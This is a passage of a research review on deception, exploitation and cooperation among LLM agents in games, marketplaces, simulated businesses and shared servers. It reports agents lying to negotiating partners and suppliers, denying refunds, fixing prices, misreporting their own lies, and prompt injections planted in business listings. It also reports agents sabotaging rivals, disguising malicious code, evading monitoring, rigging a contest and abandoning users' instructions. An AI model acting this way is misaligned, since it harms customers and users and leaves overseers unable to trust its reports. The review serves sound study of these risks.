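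- A deception-guided goal put victory above ethics. Kimi then won 90% of its contracts, with falsehoods in 70% of its turns.

Ying and colleagues argue that deception carries over to new situations better than honesty. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, the deception-guided strategies of Gemini and Qwen won every contract, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%, a difference of three scenarios. Even under the honesty goal, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under the neutral goal, and they made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues define this count as the number of deceptive claims, but they treat it as a sign of how much rhetoric honesty requires.

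The agents mostly knew when they were lying. When asked to assess their statements, they acknowledged every lie after neutral or honesty-guided revision. After deception-guided revision, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30% of their lies, and some agents described their lies as bluffing or following instructions. An owner who relies on an agent's account of its own conduct would miss these lies.

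Ying and colleagues' results support only the conclusion that agents which already lied kept lying when they lost nothing by it. Heller and Mohlin's condition, that cooperation survives only if agents lose at least as much by deceiving as they gain, would predict the same. None of this establishes that lying is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone lies, a few newcomers with any other strategy earn less than the liars. Testing that requires introducing some honest newcomers into a population of liars and comparing their payoffs, but Ying and colleagues tested one agent that revised itself once against an opponent that didn't change.

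Using an older model, GPT-4o, as client and auditor is probably a smaller problem. Two human experts also judged 50 sessions. They chose the same winner as GPT-4o 96% of the time and largely agreed with it about which turns were deceptive. But the experts, like GPT-4o, chose winners from the transcript alone. A client that could check references or remember who had failed to deliver would be much harder to fool.

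### Promises between players who meet again

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose counterparts did see whether they kept their promises. Five agents played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, rated each of the others from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness, and used these ratings in its next plan. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each combination of models and game had 20 trials.

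The clearest of the six games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3, and if all five order the expensive one, each gains $2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets a meal worth $5 more and pays only $1.20 of the extra $6, so the expensive dish is always better for the individual diner.

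All three models broke promises often in some games and rarely in others. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62%, GPT's from 15% to 97%, and Llama's from 10% to 99%. Where the models broke promises most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. The planning prompt has separate questions for what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest to the agent that the two can differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect what drives the model's behavior.

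In some games, lying declined on its own, sometimes very quickly. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Promise-breaking fell by more than half between the first round and the last in seven of the 18 pairings of a model with a game, and changed little in most of the others. GPT's promise-breaking rose from 10% to 33% in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone suffers unless somebody accepts a small loss.

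Agents that become honest again don't necessarily recover the joint gains. In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each player ends with 5 tokens if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything.

| Five copies of | Promises broken, first → last round | Average payoff, first → last round |
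|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% → 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% → 90% | 5.99 → 5.21 |

The average payoff rises by half a token for each token that the players contribute on average. By the last round, the Claude agents were therefore contributing about 2.1 tokens each, up from zero. The GPT agents had become equally truthful, but they were contributing almost nothing and evidently saying so. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's announcements also became honest while its payoff stayed at about $2. Judged by false messages alone, all three cases would count as recoveries, but joint gains rose only in the first.

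Agents can also earn high payoffs while lying often. In the diner's dilemma, five Llama agents broke 98% of their promises by announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They still earned $2.99 each, almost the highest payoff that all five could get at once. Five GPT agents broke 97% of their promises by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they earned $2 each, the equilibrium payoff. Payoffs depend on what the diners order, so the Llama agents' false announcements did no direct harm. The announcements also don't clearly count as deception in the sense used here, since nothing suggests that the agents gained from them.

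The same habit lowered payoffs in another game, El Farol, in which each of five agents chooses whether to go to a bar or stay at home. Staying at home earns 0. Up to two visitors earn 10 each, but if three or more go, each of them loses 5. Five Llama agents kept announcing that they would go and then staying at home, so they earned almost nothing. Truthful announcements could have settled which two should go. The Llama agents also rated each other's trustworthiness barely above the minimum in both games, though none of them was taking advantage of the others in the dinner game.

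### When different models meet

When groups mixed models, some models consistently earned more than others. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned $0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned $2.37. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned $0.02, while the Claude agents earned $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

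Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models treat promises. On their account, Llama takes an announcement as a commitment and cooperates in return, while GPT and Claude treat it as mere talk. Their own figures fit this poorly, because Llama cooperated more with Claude, which promised cooperation less often. The GPT agents falsely announced the cheap dish in about 79% of rounds, and the Claude agents in only 14%. Since everyone pays the same share of the bill, the payoffs imply what the agents ordered: GPT and Claude practically always chose the expensive dish, while Llama chose the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude.

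The pattern reversed in one mixed group, where two Llama agents earned $4.38 each and three GPT agents earned $1.53 each. The explanation based on promises doesn't predict this result either. The reversal supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that developers have to test actual combinations of models, because one model's behaviour on its own does not predict the outcome.

Llama's losses also didn't depend on deception. When one Claude agent joined four Llamas and announced last, it broke only 15% of its promises and earned $5.54 to their $1.98. A gap that large means it openly announced the expensive dish in more than half of the rounds. Meanwhile, the Llamas' trust in it rose from 2.9 to 4.2 out of 5. Their ratings measured whether Claude kept its word, which it mostly did, not whether dealing with it was worthwhile.

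This is outplaying, the kind of exploitation that should be easiest to learn from. The Llamas saw every announcement, order and payoff, but over ten rounds they didn't learn to protect themselves. Their only defence was to order the expensive dish too, which would have left everyone with $2 and lowered the group's total.

A payoff gap does not always indicate harm. The study's largest gap came from the El Farol game, where one Claude among four Llamas earned 8.55 a round and the Llamas earned 0.04. Claude went to the bar while the Llamas stayed at home, so it took an opportunity that five Llamas would have left unused.

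### Defectors in groups that share a resource

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, measured how much damage one uncooperative agent can do to a group. They used GovSim, a simulation in which agents discuss and then use a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, that collapses if they take too much. Groups of four agents played for up to 12 rounds. In some runs, one member followed a plan for greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first or panic buying. A separate program wrote the plan and adjusted it as the conversation went on.

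The table shows how long the resource lasted and in how many runs it lasted all 12 rounds. The figures for runs with a defector are averages over the six kinds of behaviour.

| Model | Rounds, all cooperative | Rounds, one defector | Full runs, all cooperative | Full runs, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% |
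| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that cooperative groups were perfectly stable holds only for the two GPT models. The other four models depleted their resource at least some of the time without any defector, and the weakest did so immediately, so incompetence was as destructive as exploitation in these groups.

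Greed and moving first ended the game soonest. Groups with a liar lasted longer than groups with a member who made threats or hoarded in a panic, because the liar took more gradually. Punishment did the least damage because the punisher acted only when others broke the rules. Kulshreshtha and colleagues add in the 2026 version that language-model defences caught some of these behaviours, but that others remained largely undetectable.

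The typical defector probably didn't profit. Members of a cooperative GPT-5-mini group each collected 120 units over 12 rounds. With a defector present, members averaged 55, and inequality was low enough (a Gini coefficient of about 0.2) that one member could have taken at most 45% of the total, or about 99 units. The defector would have earned more by cooperating. These figures are averages, so a patient liar may have done better. But an agent that exploits only when it expects to gain would have little reason to defect this way, so the experiment is better evidence of how defectors affect a group than of how often exploitation by default would produce defectors.

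The other three members could argue with the defector and change how much they themselves took, but they had no obvious way to exclude it. The game also ended if the resource collapsed, so recovery was impossible.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a more violent game, in which twenty agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, build up industry and arms for up to 40 turns. An agent can attack a neighbour with fewer arms and seize its industry. Polluting industry and surplus arms use up a shared biosphere, and every agent loses if it runs out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere. In some runs each agent announced whom it would attack next turn, and in some each agent saw a record of how truthful its neighbours had been.

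The agents' announcements were false 44% of the time when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% of the time when the instructions permitted it. Most of the false announcements were threats that the agent didn't carry out, or carried out against a different target. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4–2% of all announcements. Bhandary and colleagues count any mismatch between announcement and action as a lie, but some mismatches may be changes of plan, since each announcement was about the following turn and the agent had new information about its neighbours by then.

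The reputation record left the overall rate of false announcements about the same, though it made broken promises of peace even rarer. It did help the groups survive, cutting the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 13% to zero.

| Permission to lie | Reputation record | Biosphere left at the end | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
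| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

Survival was higher in the runs where agents were allowed to lie, although those runs also had slightly more attacks. This counts somewhat against the view that lying destabilizes a population, but the paper doesn't clearly explain why it happened, and the result comes from a single small model. The study grew out of a five-day workshop and has some inconsistencies. For instance, its abstract says that telling agents how much of the biosphere is left reduces depletion, but in its results, groups with a plentiful supply used up more of it once they knew.

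In another comparison, allowing announcements of any kind cut the share of runs ending in extinction from 40% to 7%, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. One possible reason is that battles destroy arms, which would otherwise use up the biosphere.

When agents in the game could see what their neighbours owned, attacks almost tripled because agents could pick out weak targets. But the average survival rate stayed at 55%, and more of the biosphere remained (23% instead of 3.5%). Hiding weaknesses could protect an individual agent in such a game, but in these runs, groups whose members could see each other's holdings did at least as well as groups whose members could not.

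### Which styles would spread

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into tournaments like Axelrod's. Each tournament started with 24 agents, two copies of each language model and of each classic strategy, such as tit-for-tat. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), and the better scorers multiplied over five phases. The language models were small ones from Google, OpenAI and, in the last tournament, Anthropic. All have since been superseded.

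Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, a tendency the researchers call catastrophic in hostile environments. Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to resume cooperation after being exploited, yet it outperformed OpenAI's model. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals.

Whether an agent should defect depends on how long its matches last, which the tournaments varied. If a match ends with probability *p* after each round, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation then earns 3/*p* in total and steady defection earns 4 + 1/*p*, so cooperation is better only when *p* is below one half. Cooperation earns 30 and defection 14 when *p* is 10%, and 12 and 8 when it is 25%. At 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.3, so an agent that defected against everyone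 in that tournament was playing well.

The language models almost always survived, but this was not very hard. A strategy with two copies vanished outright only if it scored less than half the average, although trimming the population back to 24 could also remove it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the four core tournaments only once. Five phases are also too few to show whether exploiters run out of victims. In Axelrod's simulation, the exploiter Harrington grew for about two hundred generations before it declined.

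In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had language models write strategies, which then competed in evolutionary simulations. Either cooperative or aggressive behaviour could last, depending on the underlying model's biases and the makeup of the population, according to a summary by Bhandary and colleagues. Willis and Du's group later studied larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026).

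Shi and colleagues' mixed groups allow a rough version of the test that *Evolving Deception* lacked. The next table shows results for a group of five as Claude agents replace Llama agents one by one. In the fishing game, each player can catch up to 5 fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds 15. The group averages were calculated from the reported payoffs.

| Claude agents in the group | Dinner: Claude | Dinner: Llama | Dinner: group average | Fishing: Claude | Fishing: Llama | Fishing: group average |
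|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.99 | 2.99 | – | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 5.99 | 1.95 | 2.76 | 3.58 | 2.08 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 1.24 | 2.48 | 2.80 | 1.79 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 3.34 | 0.64 | 2.26 | 2.49 | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.43 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 | 1.15 | – | 1.15 |

Claude earns more than Llama in every mixed group, so customers who copied the better-scoring agent would all end up with Claude. In the dinner game, they would then earn a third less than if they had all kept Llama. A single customer who switched back to Llama would earn $0.02 instead of $2, so the population would not recover by itself. Exploitation would therefore have destabilized the population by the definition used here.

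In the fishing game, the first few replacements help, because Claude catches fish that the Llamas would have left in the lake, but the last one makes earnings fall steeply. The group could recover, because one customer who switched back to Llama would earn 1.43 instead of 1.15 and raise the group average to 1.97. But the four remaining Claude agents would earn 2.10 each, so a customer who copied whichever model earned more would soon return to Claude.

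The dinner result is these experiments' best evidence for destabilization, but it comes from only one of six games. In the public goods and weakest-link games, five Claude agents earned more than five Llama agents, and in the weakest-link game the Claude agents kept every promise and earned the maximum. A population that moved from Llama to Claude would gain in those games. The models' behavior also stays fixed throughout, whereas real owners might give their agents new instructions long before Claude had fully replaced Llama.

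The results in the table also depend on agents being unable to choose their partners. If the Llamas could refuse to eat with Claude, they would earn $2.99 each eating separately while the Claude agents earned $2, and customers would copy Llama instead. Refusal would work only if the Llamas recognized whom to avoid, and their rising trust in the honest exploiter suggests that they wouldn't. The groups also stayed together for all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues (2026) in which cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated when partners changed, as they usually would in an open market.

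## Language-model agents in marketplaces and shared computer systems

Most agents in the previous section played games with fixed moves against partners they could not choose. Researchers have since let language-model agents haggle over real belongings, shop among competing businesses, run simulated companies and work on the same server. These agents can walk away from a deal, form an alliance or lock a rival out of a computer. This makes the experiments closer to actual use, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows the best strategy in advance.

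### Bad bargains that went unnoticed

The disciplining argument assumes that losses reveal which strategies are weak. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this assumption with real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for up to ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded on the company's chat platform without consulting anyone.

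Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus versions produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, which the employees later carried out.

Opus agents got better terms than Haiku agents, both as buyers and as sellers. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are 12–13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, a broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not control which deals took place, so part of the gap may come from Opus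 agents finding better opportunities.

The employees barely noticed. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. The employees also ranked the four versions by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

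The survey is weaker evidence than the prices. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the ranking could easily miss a moderate preference. Averaging the fairness ratings can also hide complaints, because a deal that is unfair to the buyer and one equally unfair to the seller average out to 4.

However, the employees saw all four sets of results, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one. Someone whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. This kind of comparison is one of the conditions for learning from a loss. Without it, the seller has no reason to replace the agent, and the weak strategy stays in the market.

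Opus seems to have gained through bargaining skill rather than deceit. It asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Some agents invented details, including one that blamed a late reply on moving house, but that agent was arranging a free day out with a dog. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that false statements caused the price gap.

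Anthropic also did not test whether Opus agents bargained harder with weak counterparts, such as Haiku agents, or bargained the same way with everyone.

The price gap did not reduce the total surplus, because whatever a Haiku user lost went to the other party. Missed deals could be more serious. Opus users each completed about two more deals than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average person in the real version took part in 5.4. But some of the deals that Haiku users missed probably went to other people, so the loss to the whole market was smaller than this difference suggests.

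The same market is a mild test of whether exploiting counterparts is profitable. Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, and one asked for lowball opening offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was not statistically significant after Anthropic adjusted for this. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. These results may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find an effect of prompting strategies, and the traders in this market were colleagues and Anthropic had not made it especially competitive.

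An agent that presses its advantage can lose the deal. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a supplier and a purchaser negotiated for up to ten rounds. In one version, the product cost the supplier 70 and the purchaser would pay up to 150, so a deal would create a surplus of 80. A supplier that knew the purchaser's limit captured up to 68% of the surplus. At that share, the price is about 124 and the purchaser still gains about 26.

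The outcome was much worse when the supplier's only information was that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other source. Almost no negotiations ended in a deal, so both sides got nothing. The supplier may have asked for too much because it had evidence of its strong position but not of how much the purchaser could pay. Huang and colleagues reported no such collapse when they repeated the experiment with a cost of 40 and a limit of 120, so the pattern may not be general. In the destabilizing argument, victims' defences prevent deals, but here the stronger party's own demands may have prevented them.

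### Dishonest sources of information

The argument that exploitation destabilizes ecosystems also depends on victims being unable to tell exploiters from honest agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, tested whether shopping agents could tell them apart. They built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask about their offers and pay. A customer gains only if the purchase meets every requirement. If an agent buys a $20 meal from a restaurant without the outdoor seating its customer requested, the customer loses the whole $20.

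The researchers gave some businesses manipulative descriptions. Some descriptions listed false awards or invented reviews, and others contained warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants. Some contained prompt injections, which are texts disguised as instructions to the agent. A simple injection was a command to always choose the restaurant. A stronger one combined an emergency announcement with accusations of fraud against competitors. The table shows how the customers' agents responded.

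| Customer's agent | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except that the strong injection won 1.6 of a possible 3 payments in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Large; injections often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Large; false awards and invented reviews worked as well as injections |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, rarely managed to pay anyone, so its results are weak evidence about manipulation. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The models that resisted manipulation were generally the more capable ones, which suggests that this kind of deceit may become less profitable as agents improve.

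Agents that resisted lies could still be biased towards the first offer they received. In the first-offer test, every model chose the first business to make an offer 60–100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, always took the first offer in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%).

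A business could profit from an agent's habit of accepting the first offer just by answering quickly. That would be outplaying, so a filter that catches false claims would not prevent it. The habit should be easy to correct, for example by having the agent collect three offers before choosing. It is unclear how much the habit harms customers. In a related test of the order of search results, the three businesses were identical. If the offers were also identical, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first one.

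Even without any manipulation, customers' total gain fell when the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three. The drop was 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 4.3% with GPT-4o. Neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier purchases, so these experiments measure how vulnerable the agents were at the start, but not whether losses would lead anyone to fix the problem.

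Newer models seem better at noticing lies. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose between routes or made similar decisions using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and Anthropic did not warn the agent that this could happen. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar sooner or later contradicted an honest scout. As the rate of lying rose, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

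Making every agent more suspicious would not completely solve the problem, because an agent that discounts unusual claims will ignore colleagues who know something important as well as some liars. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each agent also held private facts that the group needed to find the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

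An agent with only one source cannot detect false information by comparing sources. Huang and colleagues tested such a case with two exploration drones. The first knew the value of every location, from −1 to 2, and told the second about the available targets. The second then chose a target, and the first chose from those remaining. Both had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own second. The first drone gave false values in all eight runs, for an average of 56.2% of the locations.

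Huang and colleagues print one of these runs in full, apparently with the labels for true and reported values reversed. If the labels are corrected to match their text, the first drone lied, reporting that locations worth 2 points were poor and locations worth 1 were good. The second drone took the locations worth 1, and the first took those worth 2. Over four rounds, the first drone collected 8 points and the second collected 4. An honest report would have reversed their scores, but the team total would still have been 12, the highest possible.

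No surplus was lost, but a lasting fall in truthful communication would still count as destabilizing. The drone experiment could not test whether truthful communication would recover, because the second drone had no way to check a report.

### Simulated businesses

An agent that runs a business can also make money by lying to customers and suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending-machine business, and scores it on its bank balance after a year. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, agents in the Arena have machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

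The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with Andon Labs. They put 20 commercial models in charge of vending businesses, some alone and some in markets of four. They told the agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct, a setup close to exploitation by default.

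Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation or inventing company policies. They also fixed prices with competitors. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate because the agents' written reasoning connected it to profit. The agents had to pay for the text they processed, so thinking reduced their profits. Some went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. The article gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how often such conduct occurs.

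Successive versions of Claude differ greatly, according to reports on individual models. Futurism reported that in the arena in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this later model did less price-fixing and showed no other deception, but also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that some of the old behaviour returned with another new model, Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies.

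Claude Opus 5 followed in July. It invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechRepublic credits it with a record $11,182 in competitive play, but Andon Labs lists that figure as the model's average when playing alone. TechFeed reported that it made about $7,000 against two rivals, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

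In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three newer models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms suppliers had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. The table shows their average final balances over six games played alone and four played against each other.

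| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

These results don't show whether deceit raises earnings. Opus 4.8 was more honest and earned less than the models before it, but Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and earned less than Opus 5. The models differ in many other ways, including how well they negotiate and choose stock, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of deceit. The score counts only the final balance, so dishonesty lowers it only if someone in the simulation refuses to deal or demands money back in response.

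The changes between versions also provide little support for the premise that victims' losses lead to repairs. The agents' victims were mostly simulated customers and suppliers, and any repair would have come from the developer. Developers try to make their models more honest, and TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just presented Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model when reports of its conduct in the arena appeared. But a model can do well on a developer's general honesty tests and still deceive when profit is its only goal.

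### Cartels and alliances

Some of the agents in these simulations harmed outsiders by cooperating with each other. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. Buyers there choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

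Collusion was less consistent in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. For ten rounds, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 per unit. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs met this definition with basic instructions, and none of five did when the instructions advised the agents to value long-term returns. When the instructions also gave the agents a patient personality, three of five runs did. Andon Labs reported a similarly high rate in its other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

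These agreements can last if sellers punish undercutting. If all three sellers charge 15, they share a profit of 5, or 1.67 each per round. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes almost the whole 5 for one round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost. Undercutting is therefore more profitable only when fewer than three rounds are left. The sellers behave like reciprocators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their cooperation means customers pay higher prices.

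Measuring only the sellers' profits would miss the harm to customers, and some surplus is lost if high prices drive customers away. Customers can benefit when one cartel member betrays the others. In one of Soltes and Jung's simulations, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up after one member discovered that another was selling below the agreed price and called this a declaration of war. The undercutting member exploited its partners' trust, but its customers got a lower price.

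Agents can also ally against a competitor for a shared resource. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C each had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job on the same processor. Together they needed 30 hours, but only the first 20 were cheap, and no agent could afford its second job at the later price. An agent that finished a job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A promoted C ahead of B, sometimes writing that it was creating an ally, and C often promoted A in return. When promotion was free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours, leaving B unable to finish.

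Huang and colleagues classify this as monopolization, and it was bad for B. But under the ordinary queue, the three first jobs would have taken 18 hours, leaving two cheap hours, which was too little time for anyone's second job. No agent would have finished both jobs. The alliance let two agents do so, although only those two, rather than all three, collected the $500 bonus for a first job.

An $80 fee for each promotion ended the alliance after one exchange, so A finished both jobs but C finished only its first. The fee did not help B, whose first job needed six hours when only four cheap hours remained. The fee reduced the number of cases that met the researchers' definition of monopolization, but it also meant that one fewer agent finished both jobs.

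### Hostility without exploiters

Another Anthropic experiment, based on behaviour seen in actual use, shows how agents can come to attack each other. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a shared server and told each to rewrite a program there in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each kept finding that the others had undone its work, though they were only following their own instructions. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times with each of several models.

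Agents running on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to pass its program off as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 gave a destructive script a harmless-looking name to make it harder to find.

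Some models were much better than others at ending the conflict. Anthropic classified an outcome as a truce when all the agents agreed to a settlement, and as a settlement by force when one agent locked the others out.

| Model | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one agent had first locked out the others |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
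| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly settled by force or not settled, with dozens of runs unresolved after four hours |

Agents made truces when they realized that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. Groups still fighting after four hours may have been destabilized, but not those that made peace on their own. More capable agents were not always more peaceful from the start. The Mythos models often locked others out before looking for a settlement.

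These agents attacked because they misunderstood an honest conflict, not because anyone was exploiting a weakness for profit. This supports the premise that agents that can't tell what others intend may protect themselves by hiding or striking first. It also means secrecy and sabotage are poor evidence that a population contains exploiters. A rule against exploitation would not have prevented this conflict, but clear ownership of the server might have.

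A truce among agents can also serve their users poorly. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest program and let the winner keep the server. The agent using Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but were likely to favour it, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The three agents were copies of one model, which may make agreement easier than it would be between agents from different companies.

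Agents can also do worse because they behave alike. Anthropic found that agents that talked to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut their rewards. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The group lost most of the benefit of the shared system, even though this was not exploitation.

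## Deployed software: trading bots, web crawlers and assistants

The experiments so far were short, and little real money depended on them. On the Ethereum blockchain, bots have profited from other people's trades since at least 2020, so victims and exploiters have had years to respond to each other. Websites have begun a similar struggle with crawlers that collect text for AI companies, and online shops have begun one with their customers' assistants. Nobody can rerun these cases without the exploiters for comparison, but they show how owners respond to real losses.

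### A sandwich trade

Ethereum is a public ledger on which people trade digital tokens. A new trade normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a block producer adds it to the ledger. Many trades go through an automated pool that raises a token's price whenever someone buys it. A bot that detects a purchase waiting in the queue can buy the token first, let that purchase push the price up further, and then sell. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

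*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025, when someone wanted to spend 0.83 ether on a token called RATO. Three trades ran one after another.

1. A bot bought 319.5 million RATO for 1.586925 ether.
2. The victim's 0.83 ether bought 157.4 million RATO at the higher price.
3. The bot sold its 319.5 million RATO for 1.641604 ether.

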